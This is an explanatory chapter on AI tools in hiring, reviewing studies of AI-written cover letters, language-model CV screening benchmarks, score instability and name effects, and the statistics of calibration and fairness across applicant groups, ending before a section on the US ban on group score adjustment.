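### Applications written with AI

Language models give employers a particular reason to expect such changes. A tailored cover letter used to take effort, so it revealed something about its writer.

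In April 2023, Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, gave some of its paying members a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job in one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied 5.8 million bids for 114,244 web programming and marketing jobs before and after the launch. It measured how tailored a letter was by the cosine similarity between the weighted word counts of the letter and the job description, which is close to how the simplest matching software scores a CV. Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and people whose earlier letters were less tailored gained the most from access to it.

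The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51.8%. It fell even for letters the tool had not written, probably because employers could not tell which letters it had written. Employers relied more on track records, and the correlation between callbacks and reputation scores rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, though they followed the market for only about five months after the launch.

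Callbacks show what employers believed, not whether tailored letters had stopped predicting good work. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked at completed jobs on the same site. They used a language model to grade proposals for coding jobs on nine criteria, such as whether the text responded to the specific job. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better than average helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By 2024, that had fallen to $14.85. The grade also no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job successfully.

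To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Real employers still had some information from proposals, so the simulation is more extreme than the market Galdin and Silbert observed.

Galdin and Silbert also explain why they did not grade proposals with a model trained on past successes. Text features that predicted success before 2023 did so because of how the market worked then, and they might not predict it later. The same reasoning applies to any hiring classifier trained on old cover letters.

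Experiments have found smaller effects. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, 343 people wrote pitches for jobs or business ideas, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Only half the pitches were in a field the writer knew. Another 801 people with relevant experience estimated the chance that each writer was an expert. By two measures, ChatGPT made these judgements 4% to 9% less accurate. But the Brier score (the average squared error) rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which was within the margin of error. Anyone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the evaluators did badly even when the pitches were written without ChatGPT.

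The evaluators' average estimate was 45% with or without ChatGPT, so comparing only average predictions with average outcomes would have missed the problem. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, however, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and there was some evidence that it made judgements more accurate.

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran a field experiment with 137 students and recruiters from four large companies. Access to ChatGPT raised the recruiters' ratings of the students' letters by 0.22 standard deviations, with larger gains for weaker applicants, but did not significantly affect the students' chances of an interview. The recruiters cared most about the section on motivation, which ChatGPT did not significantly improve. But when the researchers had ChatGPT grade the letters, it consistently gave higher scores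 to those it had helped to write. Using ChatGPT could therefore raise an applicant's automated score without much changing a recruiter's judgment.

Suppose that 50 of the 215 people in the invented pool's 30% group who would fail use AI to improve their applications, and the hiring tool moves them to the 70% group. That group now has 55 successes among 160 people, or 34%, so the corrected figure of 50% is too high again. The base rate is still 20%, so a base-rate adjustment would do nothing. Refitting the correction would give the right figure of 34%, but the AUC has dropped from 0.80 to 0.77, and no recalibration can restore it.

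All this evidence comes from tools available in 2023 and 2024, and applicants now have much better ones. Most of it also concerns freelance work or short written pitches, so the size of the effect on ordinary hiring is uncertain. An employer with enough outcome data can measure the effect by fitting the calibration slope separately for applicants from before and after 2023. The employer could also give cover letters less weight and work history more, as employers on Freelancer.com did, but Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

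## What tests of hiring systems have found

Most research tests of hiring systems do not measure calibration, because the researchers have no record of how applicants later performed. Instead, they compare scores with something easier to get, such as an employer's decision to interview someone, a human rating, or a pair of CVs written so that one is clearly better. These tests can reveal serious faults, but a tool could pass them all and still give a 70% chance of success to applicants who succeed half the time.

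### Calibration against later events

The most direct evidence would be a reliability diagram comparing a deployed tool's probabilities with job performance. None of the studies discussed here contains one, though suppliers may have unpublished ones. The closest is *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026), which has reliability diagrams for three large employers in Mexico. Its outcome is whether a worker stays longer than 90 days, which is a weak measure of job performance.

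The three firms recruit warehouse, delivery and shop workers through a platform that asks 42 questions over WhatsApp. Before using the answers to screen anyone, each firm gave the questions to people it had hired in its usual way and recorded who stayed. The researchers used these 8,119 records to build and test a retention model for each firm. Before the researchers corrected the models with Platt scaling, predicted and actual retention differed by 8.4, 8.8 and 6.3 points.

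This design avoids one form of selective labels, since the new tool had no influence on whom the firms hired. But the firms' usual methods had already screened out some applicants, and the 172,242 applications that arrived after the launch have no retention outcomes. Applicants may also answer differently from employees, who already have the job and so gain less by claiming to follow every instruction easily. The probabilities could therefore be accurate for the new employees but not for the applicants.

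Alidaee and colleagues found that each firm's model had an AUC of at least 0.85 for that firm's own workers. When they applied one firm's model to another firm's workers, it did no better than chance, even though all the workers had answered the same questions. A supplier's reliability diagram from one client is therefore weak evidence of calibration at another, even when both recruit for similar work.

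Li and colleagues sorted interviewed applicants into groups by algorithm score and plotted the average hiring rate in each group. Such a plot can show whether applicants with higher scores are hired more often, but a hire is still the employer's decision.

### Predicting employers' decisions

RecruitBench, the Stanford student project by Sood, tests whether software can predict which candidates get an interview. It covers 1,594 candidates for 18 jobs at startups. Professional recruiters had already found and screened all of them, so few were obviously unsuitable. The employers interviewed 31.1% of them. Sood set aside 470 candidates for testing and compared simple methods with several ways of using GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model.

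| Method | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Length of the CV | 0.467 |
| Similarity of word counts | 0.483 |
| BM25, a standard search formula | 0.510 |
| Keyword rules like those in recruitment software | 0.545 |
| GPT-5.2 with the CV and job details | 0.620 |
| The same, plus similar candidates accepted earlier | 0.630 |
| The same, plus a persona of the hiring manager | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.2 with both additions | 0.685 |

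The persona came from a transcript of the hiring manager explaining what they wanted. With 470 candidates, the margin of error on each AUC is about ±0.055, so the ranking of the four GPT-5.2 versions is uncertain. The figures for the simple methods may also come from a different set of people. Sood writes that every method was tested on the same candidates, but the table lists a precision of 31.1% for accepting everybody, which is the interview rate among all 1,594 candidates. The rate in the test set was 30.2%.

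A larger problem is that Sood calculated each AUC over all the jobs together, although pass rates ranged from 11.8% to 52.7% across them. If the jobs had similar numbers of candidates, scoring each candidate only by the job's pass rate would give an AUC of roughly 0.65. The best result of 0.685 could therefore partly reflect how often different hiring managers agree to interviews, as well as the ability to tell candidates apart. An AUC for each job would separate the two. Sood's breakdown by job instead uses F1, which combines the share of recommended candidates who got an interview with the share of interviewed candidates whom the tool recommended. For the simplest GPT-5.2 version, F1 ranged from 0 to 0.842, so in at least one job it recommended none of the candidates who got an interview.

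RecruitBench also reports an improvement in "calibration", but uses the word to mean the share of scores that fell within ranges Sood had set as acceptable. Sood used a language model to generate 26 artificial CVs and gave each a range, such as 8.5 to 10 for a perfect match and 2.5 to 4.5 for someone who lacks the main requirement. The share rose from 34.1% to 41.3% when the software scored jobs for a candidate in batches of six instead of all 18 at once. The measure involves no probabilities or outcomes, so an employer cannot use it to judge whether a candidate who scores 8.5 is likely to be hired or to do well in the job.

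Anzenberg and three colleagues, all employees of Eightfold, compared the company's Match Score product with nine language models, using data from Eightfold's own audit records. On roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, Match Score had an AUC of 0.85, and the language models had AUCs from 0.74 to 0.77. The margins of error are tiny, so chance does not explain the gap.

The comparison favored Match Score, though, because it had learned from earlier hiring decisions, while the language models got a standard prompt and no examples. Sood's results suggest that more information about the job might have helped them. The language models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are also well behind those available in 2026. The paper does not rule out that recruiters saw the match scores before choosing whom to interview, in which case the scores may have influenced the decisions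 they predicted. An employer could test the claim by having Match Score and a current language model score its own applicants before recruiters decide, without showing recruiters the scores.

### Agreement with human raters

Other researchers ask whether a model gives the same ratings as people. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of 736 real CVs, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of students, four of whom rated every CV. On a sample of 60 CVs, the students' ratings agreed closely with those of three experienced recruiters, so the students' inexperience probably mattered little.

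The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was 0.57 for work experience, 0.41 for education, 0.38 for skills and 0.34 for certifications. These correlations are low, but much of the disagreement was about how to use the scale. If a job required no certificates and a candidate had none, the human raters gave 3, for meeting the requirements, while GPT-4 gave 1. Vaishampayan and colleagues examined the largest disagreements and found 415 that arose from different scoring criteria like this, and only 35 in which GPT-4 had misread or invented something.

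A clearer prompt could remove many of the disagreements over criteria and so raise the correlation, but that would not show that either set of ratings predicts good work. In 109 other cases, GPT-4's assessments differed from the raters' on whether a qualification was relevant. One candidate for a project manager's job at a construction company had a construction safety certificate, which a human rater counted in the candidate's favour and GPT-4's output labelled unrelated. The human rater seems to have been right in this case, but most such disputes have no obvious answer.

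### Choosing between CVs with a known answer

Castleman and colleagues built pairs of CVs in which one candidate is better by design, so they did not have to rely on human opinion. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write a basic CV that met the requirements of each. They made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. The better candidate in each pair has every qualification the other has, plus at least one more, so any sensible recruiter should prefer her.

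Nine language models compared the pairs and could abstain. They also compared pairs with equal qualifications, for which the right response is to abstain. The researchers made each equal pair by rewording one CV and adding different signs of race or gender, such as a name or an award. In the table, ranges show the figures for CVs written by Claude and by Gemini. The last two columns cover only software engineering jobs, and the real CVs came from a Reddit forum.

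| Model | Right choice, one qualification apart | Right choice, three apart | Right choice, real CVs | Abstained between equals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 90% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 90% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 81% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 83% | 90% |
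| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 66% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 43% | 96% |

Abstentions made up 94% of Llama 3.3 70B's errors. On the real CVs, it chose the better candidate in 43% of cases, below the 50% expected from choosing at random without abstaining, but it abstained in the other 57%, so it almost never chose the weaker one. An employer that sends abstentions to a recruiter could use this model safely, although the recruiter would have a lot of extra work. Llama 3.1 8B is more dangerous despite its higher accuracy, because it chose the weaker candidate in about 13% of the real pairs.

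The models made the opposite mistake when the two applicants were equal. Llama 3.1 8B abstained in only 18% of these pairs and Gemma 3 12B in 37%, so both usually picked a winner where there was none. The models sometimes invented a reason, such as "better formatting" when the two CVs had similar formats. Software that must rank every applicant cannot abstain, so it will put one of two equal applicants first for no good reason, and a recruiter who sees only the ranking won't know that they were equal.

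The stronger models do well on Castleman's test, and newer ones may do better, but real applicants rarely form pairs in which one is clearly better. One may have more experience and the other a more relevant degree, with no predetermined right answer. Artificial cases can be much easier than real ones. In Sood's results, the best GPT-5.2 version had an AUC of 0.98 on the 26 artificial cases and 0.685 on real candidates. Passing Castleman's test therefore shows only that a tool can recognise obvious differences, though a tool that fails it is unfit to screen CVs.

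### Different answers to different questions

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) uses the same method of building CVs to study how the form of the question changes the answer. The researchers took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, including software, legal, medical and teaching jobs. For each, they created one CV with all the required qualifications and 14 variants with one to three qualifications removed or added, for a total of 210 CVs. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, assessed each CV 20 times.

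The researchers also had experts compare edited CVs with the originals, with the changes highlighted. Of the experts' 186 judgements, 79.6% matched the intended order. This makes the order plausible, but even experts did not always think a missing requirement made a candidate weaker.

In one part of the experiment, the models gave a score from 0 to 100. In another, they answered whether to shortlist or reject the candidate. For each model, Roy and colleagues then looked for the cutoff that best reproduced its own yes-or-no answers. They measured the match with balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares:

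balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "shortlist" answers at or above the cutoff + share of "reject" answers below it)

The last two columns count the jobs in which removing three required qualifications had the right effect.

| Model | Best cutoff | Balanced accuracy | Jobs where average score fell | Jobs where shortlisting became rarer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% | 13 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
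| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Roy and colleagues say that the range of cutoffs, from 53 to 73, indicates poor calibration, meaning that a model's scores don't consistently match its own yes-or-no answers and that the same score means different things for different models. They could not compare scores with outcomes because the candidates do not exist. A model with a best cutoff of 73 may be no better or worse calibrated against outcomes than one with a best cutoff of 53.

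The same score can go with different recommendations from different models, which matters to an employer whose supplier changes models. Suppose the employer uses a cutoff of 65 and the supplier replaces MiniMax-M3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before the change, the employer rejected candidates who scored 60, although MiniMax usually recommended shortlisting them. After the change, it lets through candidates who score 70, although DeepSeek more often recommends rejecting them. The same missing qualification can also lower the score by very different amounts. For a software job, removing the evidence of database skills lowered the score by about 20 points in GPT-OSS-120B and 4 in Nemotron-3-Ultra.

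Scores reflected missing qualifications much more reliably than yes-or-no answers did. In the software job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones to the original. MiniMax shortlisted every version every time. These results are broadly consistent, since 59.5 is still above MiniMax's best cutoff of 53. But a recruiter who sees only "shortlist" can't tell a candidate who lacks three required qualifications from one who has them all.

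The comparison is less fair to yes-or-no answers when the researchers add qualifications to the CV. The original CV already meets every requirement, so a model may shortlist it in all 20 runs, leaving no room for the shortlisting rate to rise. The scores also count as correct if their average moves by a fraction of a point, which may be too little to affect any decision.

Asking for separate evidence on each requirement did not fully solve the problem. All four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but their detection rate for missing ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. An employer that uses a checklist for mandatory requirements should therefore test it by deliberately removing a required qualification from some CVs.

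The order of the candidates also affected the results. When Roy and colleagues showed two CVs side by side, every model chose the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. With four CVs, the best one was most likely to be chosen when it came last, and less likely the closer it was to the top. Castleman and colleagues put their pairs in random order, so a preference for either position would have lowered their accuracy figures without showing up in them. Employers can guard against this effect by running every comparison in both orders and treating a changed answer as a tie.

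Models also disagree with one another on yes-or-no questions. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, reached different final judgements on 39% of CVs. The researchers intended to use these judgements as the correct answers for testing other systems. They argue that the disagreement reflects how recruiters differ, but it also means that a system's measured accuracy could depend heavily on which model supplied the answers.

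### Variation from one run to the next

Some systems also give different results when they assess the same CV more than once. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight widely used AI platforms and found that variation between runs on identical CVs ranged from almost nothing to 29.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a change in 2.5% of the pairs they scored repeatedly with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Repeatability therefore seems to depend on the product, so an employer has to measure it for the one it uses. An employer can do this in an afternoon by scoring 100 applications ten times each and counting how many fall above the cutoff in some runs and below it in others.

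The problem is older than language models. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products that predicted personality from applicants' material, and found both too unreliable to count as valid personality tests. According to Webster, irrelevant changes, such as using a different file format for a CV, altered the results. The audit team distinguished between stable scores, which a fixed cutoff requires, and a stable ranking of candidates, which is enough for a shortlist.

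A system may give stable scores without evaluating candidates. Webster also submitted CVs that did not fit the job and CVs stuffed with keywords, and several platforms that had seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. A tool that gives almost everybody 75 will pass a repeatability test and may show no differences between demographic groups. An employer should therefore check both repeatability and whether the tool separates obviously good candidates from obviously bad ones. It should also try small changes to the text, since Nair and colleagues found that masking details could replace most of the candidates on a shortlist.

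### Summaries that change with the name

Some employers have a language model summarise each CV, and a recruiter or a second model then judges the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the candidate's name affects this process. The researchers assembled 1,073 artificial CVs from standard US job descriptions and matched them with real job advertisements. They made eight copies of each CV, identical except for the name, which was associated with a particular race and gender. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the candidate suited the job.

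Changing the candidate's name had little effect on the factual sentences. It usually had little effect on the fourth sentence too, but in a small share of cases the wording changed noticeably. For a chief executive's job, one version credited the candidate with "the ability to direct staff", while another, under a different name, used "staff management", which sounds more like something the candidate has done.

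To see whether such differences mattered, Nghiem and colleagues had two models rate the candidates' fit from 1 to 10. These judges saw either the CV, the fourth sentence alone or the full summary. The researchers counted how often the eight copies of one application differed by at least two points. They also calculated how often two copies fell on opposite sides of a cutoff of 6:

flip rate = k × (8 − k) ÷ 28

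Here *k* is the number of copies that reach the cutoff, and 28 is the number of possible pairs. If two of the eight copies reach it, the flip rate is 12 ÷ 28, or 43%. The table gives averages over 5,000 applications, with summaries written by Google's Gemma.

| What the judge saw | Copies differ by 2 points or more, GPT-4o mini judging | Same, Gemma judging | Flip rate, GPT-4o mini judging | Flip rate, Gemma judging |
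|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CV | 5.4% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Judging the fourth sentence alone was clearly the least stable method, so a recruiter who skips to this final assessment would be relying on the least dependable part of the summary. The full summary was about as stable as the CV on average, so the experiment doesn't show that summaries are harmful in general. However, among the tenth of applications whose fourth sentence varied most in wording, 15.2% of full summaries led to differences of two points or more, compared with 7.2% of the CVs.

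When judges saw only the fourth sentence, no group of names consistently gained or lost. An audit that compares average scores between groups would probably find nothing wrong, even though some candidates would pass under one name and fail under another. Roy and colleagues also found no significant overall effect for Indian surnames, but GPT-OSS-120B scored the same CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy.

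Names do not account for all such gaps. Nghiem and colleagues also ran every summary twice with the same name. Of the applications where changing the name produced an unusually large shift in the tone of the fourth sentence, between 72% and 88% also had an unusually large shift when the name stayed the same. Most of these applications had unstable summaries regardless of the name, perhaps because the candidate was a poor match or had a complicated career, both of which made large shifts more likely. The flip rates in the table include this instability.

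Rerunning an application with the same name is therefore an easy check for employers, because it requires no information about the applicant's race or gender. If the summary or score changes substantially, the application can go to a recruiter, who should read the CV itself. The check would miss the 12% to 28% of name-sensitive cases that look stable when the name stays the same, so employers would still need to test some applications with the names changed. The rates in a current product could also be quite different, because the tests used artificial CVs and fairly small or old models, and no recruiters took part.

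## Calibration across groups of applicants

Swapping the name on a CV shows whether a tool reacts to names, but not whether its probabilities are equally accurate for women and men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that language models scored identical Japanese CVs 0.16 points higher out of 10 under female names, and that removing the names removed nearly all of the gap. A tool that never sees a name can still misjudge something that differs between groups, such as career breaks. To find such errors, an employer has to compare the tool's probabilities with outcomes in each group.

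### One score with two success rates

In the invented pool, 110 applicants have a corrected probability of 50%, and half of them would succeed. Suppose that 55 of the 110 have had a career break. If 33 of the applicants with a break would succeed and 22 of those without one would, the success rates are 60% and 40%. The corrected probability is then 10 percentage points too low for applicants with a break and 10 points too high for the rest, but the reliability table shows no gap because the two errors cancel.

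Calibration can differ between groups of applicants when the link between scores and performance differs. Portland State University's course outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* notes that the line relating test scores to performance may have a different slope or starting point for different ethnic groups or for men and women.

Such errors are hard to detect in small groups. The Wilson interval is 47% to 72% for the applicants with a career break and 28% to 53% for the others. Both intervals include 50%, so neither group's results alone show that the score is wrong. Comparing the groups directly is more sensitive. They differ by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 18, so the score probably means different things for the two groups.

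For a smaller group, the employer can combine all the scores and compare the total number of successes with the expected number:

expected successes = sum of stated probabilities

standard deviation = √(sum of [probability × (1 − probability)])

A group of 100 people with the same mix of corrected scores as the invented pool should produce 20 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so any number from 14 to 26 is compatible with good calibration. If the group's true expected number is 15, its scores are a third too high, but one sample of 100 would often fail to show it. Shrinkage works for groups as well as for jobs, but a shrunk estimate of almost no error for a group of 20 people may only reflect a lack of data.

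Selective labels can distort the comparison too. If recruiters set a higher bar for one group, the people they hire from it will tend to do better than their scores predict. The tool will seem to underrate the group even if its scores are right for the group's applicants as a whole. Some employers also have no record of who belongs to which group. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), which analyses 15 US civil enforcement actions, lists missing group data among the practical obstacles to investigating algorithms.

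### Equal calibration, unequal errors

Suppose a tool gives every applicant a score of either 20% or 60%, and both scores are perfectly calibrated in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. The employer interviews only the applicants who score 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants with a score of 60% | 500 | 250 |
| Applicants with a score of 20% | 500 | 750 |
| Applicants who would succeed | 400 | 300 |
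| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |
| Success rate among those interviewed | 60% | 60% |
| Potential successes rejected | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Potential failures interviewed | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

A good applicant from group B is twice as likely to miss out on an interview as a good applicant from group A, even though the scores are calibrated. A larger share of B's good applicants have the low score, and the tool can't distinguish them from the other applicants who have it.

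### What the impossibility results rule out

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that no scoring method can avoid this kind of conflict except in two special cases. They consider three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who would succeed have the same average score in both groups.
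3. People who would fail have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts every outcome perfectly. The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of successes. Let x be the average score of people who would fail and y the average score of people who would succeed. If conditions 2 and 3 hold, x and y are the same in both groups, so in the example:

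Group A: 600x + 400y = 400

Group B: 700x + 300y = 300

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the example, the averages are 50% and 40% for people who would succeed, and 33% and 26% for people who would fail.

The theorem assumes only that each person either succeeds or fails and that the scores are calibrated in both groups. It holds whether software or a recruiter produces the scores, and whether or not the scores take account of the applicant's group. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a method can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

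However, two of the conditions can still be met together. Conditions 2 and 3 can both hold if the employer gives up calibration. Calibration can also hold with condition 2. For example, if the tool gave everyone in group A a score of 40%, the scores would still be calibrated, and people who would succeed would average 40% in both groups. But the scores would no longer help the employer decide whom to interview in group A.

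Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for decisions made with a cutoff. Let b be a group's base rate, s the success rate among those interviewed, and m the share of potential successes that the employer rejects. Then:

share of potential failures interviewed = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − s) ÷ s × (1 − m)

For group A, this gives 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.75 = 33%, and for group B, 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.50 = 14%, as in the table. If s is the same in both groups but b is not, the groups cannot have equal rates of both errors unless everyone above the cutoff succeeds.

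Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's defenders replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Both claims were correct, which was possible because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The group with the higher base rate suffered more from false alarms, because a high score harms a defendant. In hiring, applicants are harmed by low scores instead, so the group with the lower base rate in the example loses more of its good applicants.

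### Which property should come first?

Those who put calibration first argue that a score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 60% meant an actual chance of 70% in one group and 50% in the other, a manager would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. According to Chouldechova, calibration within groups is also a widely accepted standard in educational and psychological testing.

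A calibrated tool can still be very unfair. Suppose 30% of the applicants in group B are good, and the supplier gives everyone in the group a score of 30%. The scores would be calibrated, but a cutoff of 50% would reject the whole group. A calibration test would not reveal that the supplier had failed to collect the information that distinguishes the group's good applicants from the rest.

People who prioritise equal error rates argue that two applicants who would do the job equally well should have the same chance of an interview, and that a good applicant in group B has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of rejection. Chouldechova suggests that different cutoffs for different groups may sometimes be the best approach. Equalising only one of the two error rates while keeping the success rate among selected people equal across groups can make the other error rate more unequal.

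Equalising both error rates can mean rejecting stronger applicants while interviewing weaker ones. In the example, the employer could do it by interviewing 375 of A's 500 high scorers, chosen at random, along with all 250 of B's high scorers and 94 of B's low scorers. In each group, it would then reject 44% of the potential successes and interview 25% of the potential failures. But it would turn away 125 people from group A with a 60% chance of success while interviewing 94 from group B with a 20% chance. The rate of wrongful rejections would rise from 25% to 44% in group A and fall only from 50% to 44% in group B. The success rate among B's interviewees would also drop from 60% to 49%, which would give interviewers a reason to discount them.

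Better information is a more promising remedy. Suppose a work sample shows that 200 of B's 750 low scorers and 133 of A's 500 have a 60% chance of success, while the rest have a chance of about 5%. If the employer interviews those 333 people too, it rejects 5% of the potential successes in A and 10% in B. The rates still differ, as the theorems require, but the gap has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 5 and both groups are better off. The employer must pay for the test and the extra interviews.

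A third view is that the measured outcomes are biased, so calibrating scores to them does little to show that the scores are fair. Chouldechova acknowledges this problem in her data, which include only detected offences. In the figures she cites, US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did, and the share who did may differ between groups.

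The hiring equivalent is a biased supervisor. Suppose that supervisors record a quarter of B's good employees as failures, whatever their score. The 300 recorded successes in group B then represent 400 real ones, so the groups' true base rates are equal. Of the 250 people in B with a score of 60%, 200, or 80%, would do the job well. The tool underrates them but passes a calibration test perfectly, because the test relies on the supervisors' ratings.

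This objection applies equally to error rates, which the employer calculates from the same ratings, so it is a reason to improve the outcome measure, not to prefer one fairness criterion over the other. An employer can check whether a gap between groups persists when it replaces supervisor ratings with measured output, or with work that assessors grade without knowing who did it.

The choice of outcome can affect whether a tool appears calibrated across groups. *A Brave New World of Hiring* reports a field experiment in which a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters assessed the same interviews for technology jobs. Shortlists based on the AI scores contained over 10 percentage points more women than the recruiters' shortlists, and over 7 percentage points more candidates from under-represented racial minorities. If recruiters' ratings were the outcome, the tool would seem to overrate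 these groups. But its scores were generally at least twice as predictive of employment a year later as the recruiters' ratings. This supports the tool over the recruiters, but it does not show that the scores are calibrated within each group.

### Calibration over many overlapping groups

Calibration for men and women, and separately for younger and older applicants, doesn't guarantee calibration for older women. Suppose 200 people have a score of 50%, with 50 in each combination of sex and age:

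| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men who succeed | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Women who succeed | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Both sexes | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

Every total is exactly 50%, but the score is 10 points wrong in all four combinations. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that addresses this problem. The developer lists many groups, which may overlap, and requires the scores to be calibrated in all of them to within a chosen tolerance:

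for every listed group and every score p, the success rate is within the tolerance of p

A developer can achieve this with a loop that finds a combination of group and score where the gap exceeds the tolerance, moves those applicants' scores by the size of the gap, and repeats until none remain. The loop must end because each step lowers the Brier score by the combination's share of applicants times the square of the gap. If the developer ignores combinations with less than 5% of applicants or gaps below 10 points, each step lowers the Brier score by at least 0.0005. The invented tool's corrected Brier score is 0.122, so the loop would need at most 244 steps.

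The loop works only with reliable success rates, which require a lot of data. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and five scores make 200 combinations. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 outcomes, so 200 combinations would need over 19,000 outcomes, even if applicants were evenly spread. Even then, about 10 of the 200 would seem miscalibrated by chance. Keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5% would take about 335 outcomes per combination, or 67,000 in total.

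The invented pool averages five applicants per combination, so the employer could check only a few broad groups. A supplier could combine data from many clients, but Alidaee and colleagues' results from Mexico, where one firm's model was useless at another, suggest that the combined data could be misleading. Multicalibration is still a form of calibration within groups, so the impossibility results apply to it too.

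### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Employers without outcome data can compare selection rates. The usual US yardstick comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* explains the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate is substantially lower than another's if the ratio between them is below 80%:

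selection-rate ratio = lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate

In the two-group example the ratio is 25% ÷ 50% = 0.50, so the tool fails. With the work sample, the selection rates become 63% and 45% and the ratio rises to 0.71, but the tool still fails. The rule doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool with perfect calibration in both groups can fail it, and a lottery would normally pass it in a large pool.

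Stricter cutoffs make an employer more likely to break the four-fifths rule. According to Portland State University's outline, if an employer selects 10% of the majority group, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between the groups' average test scores is enough to break it. (The exact figure for two bell curves of equal width is 0.12.) If the employer selects half of the majority group, the difference has to be about 0.25.

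The ratio is also unreliable in small groups. If an employer selects half of a large group and 4 out of 10 people in a small one, the ratio is 0.8 and the tool just passes. If the employer selects one fewer person from the small group, the ratio falls to 0.6 and the tool fails. In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, warned that meeting the rule might not be enough to show that a tool is lawful. Courts often use tests of statistical significance instead.

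The rule's official status is now uncertain. On 16 October 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the agency's interpretive guidelines (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). A separate proposal would end the guidelines' record-keeping requirements, so employers might collect less of the data they need to test calibration by group. Neither change would repeal the statute that lets applicants sue over unequal effects. Statistics on those effects can also be evidence of intentional discrimination (National Law Review, *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding*, 2026). Some places also have bias-audit laws, which a later section covers.

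### The US ban on adjusting scores by group

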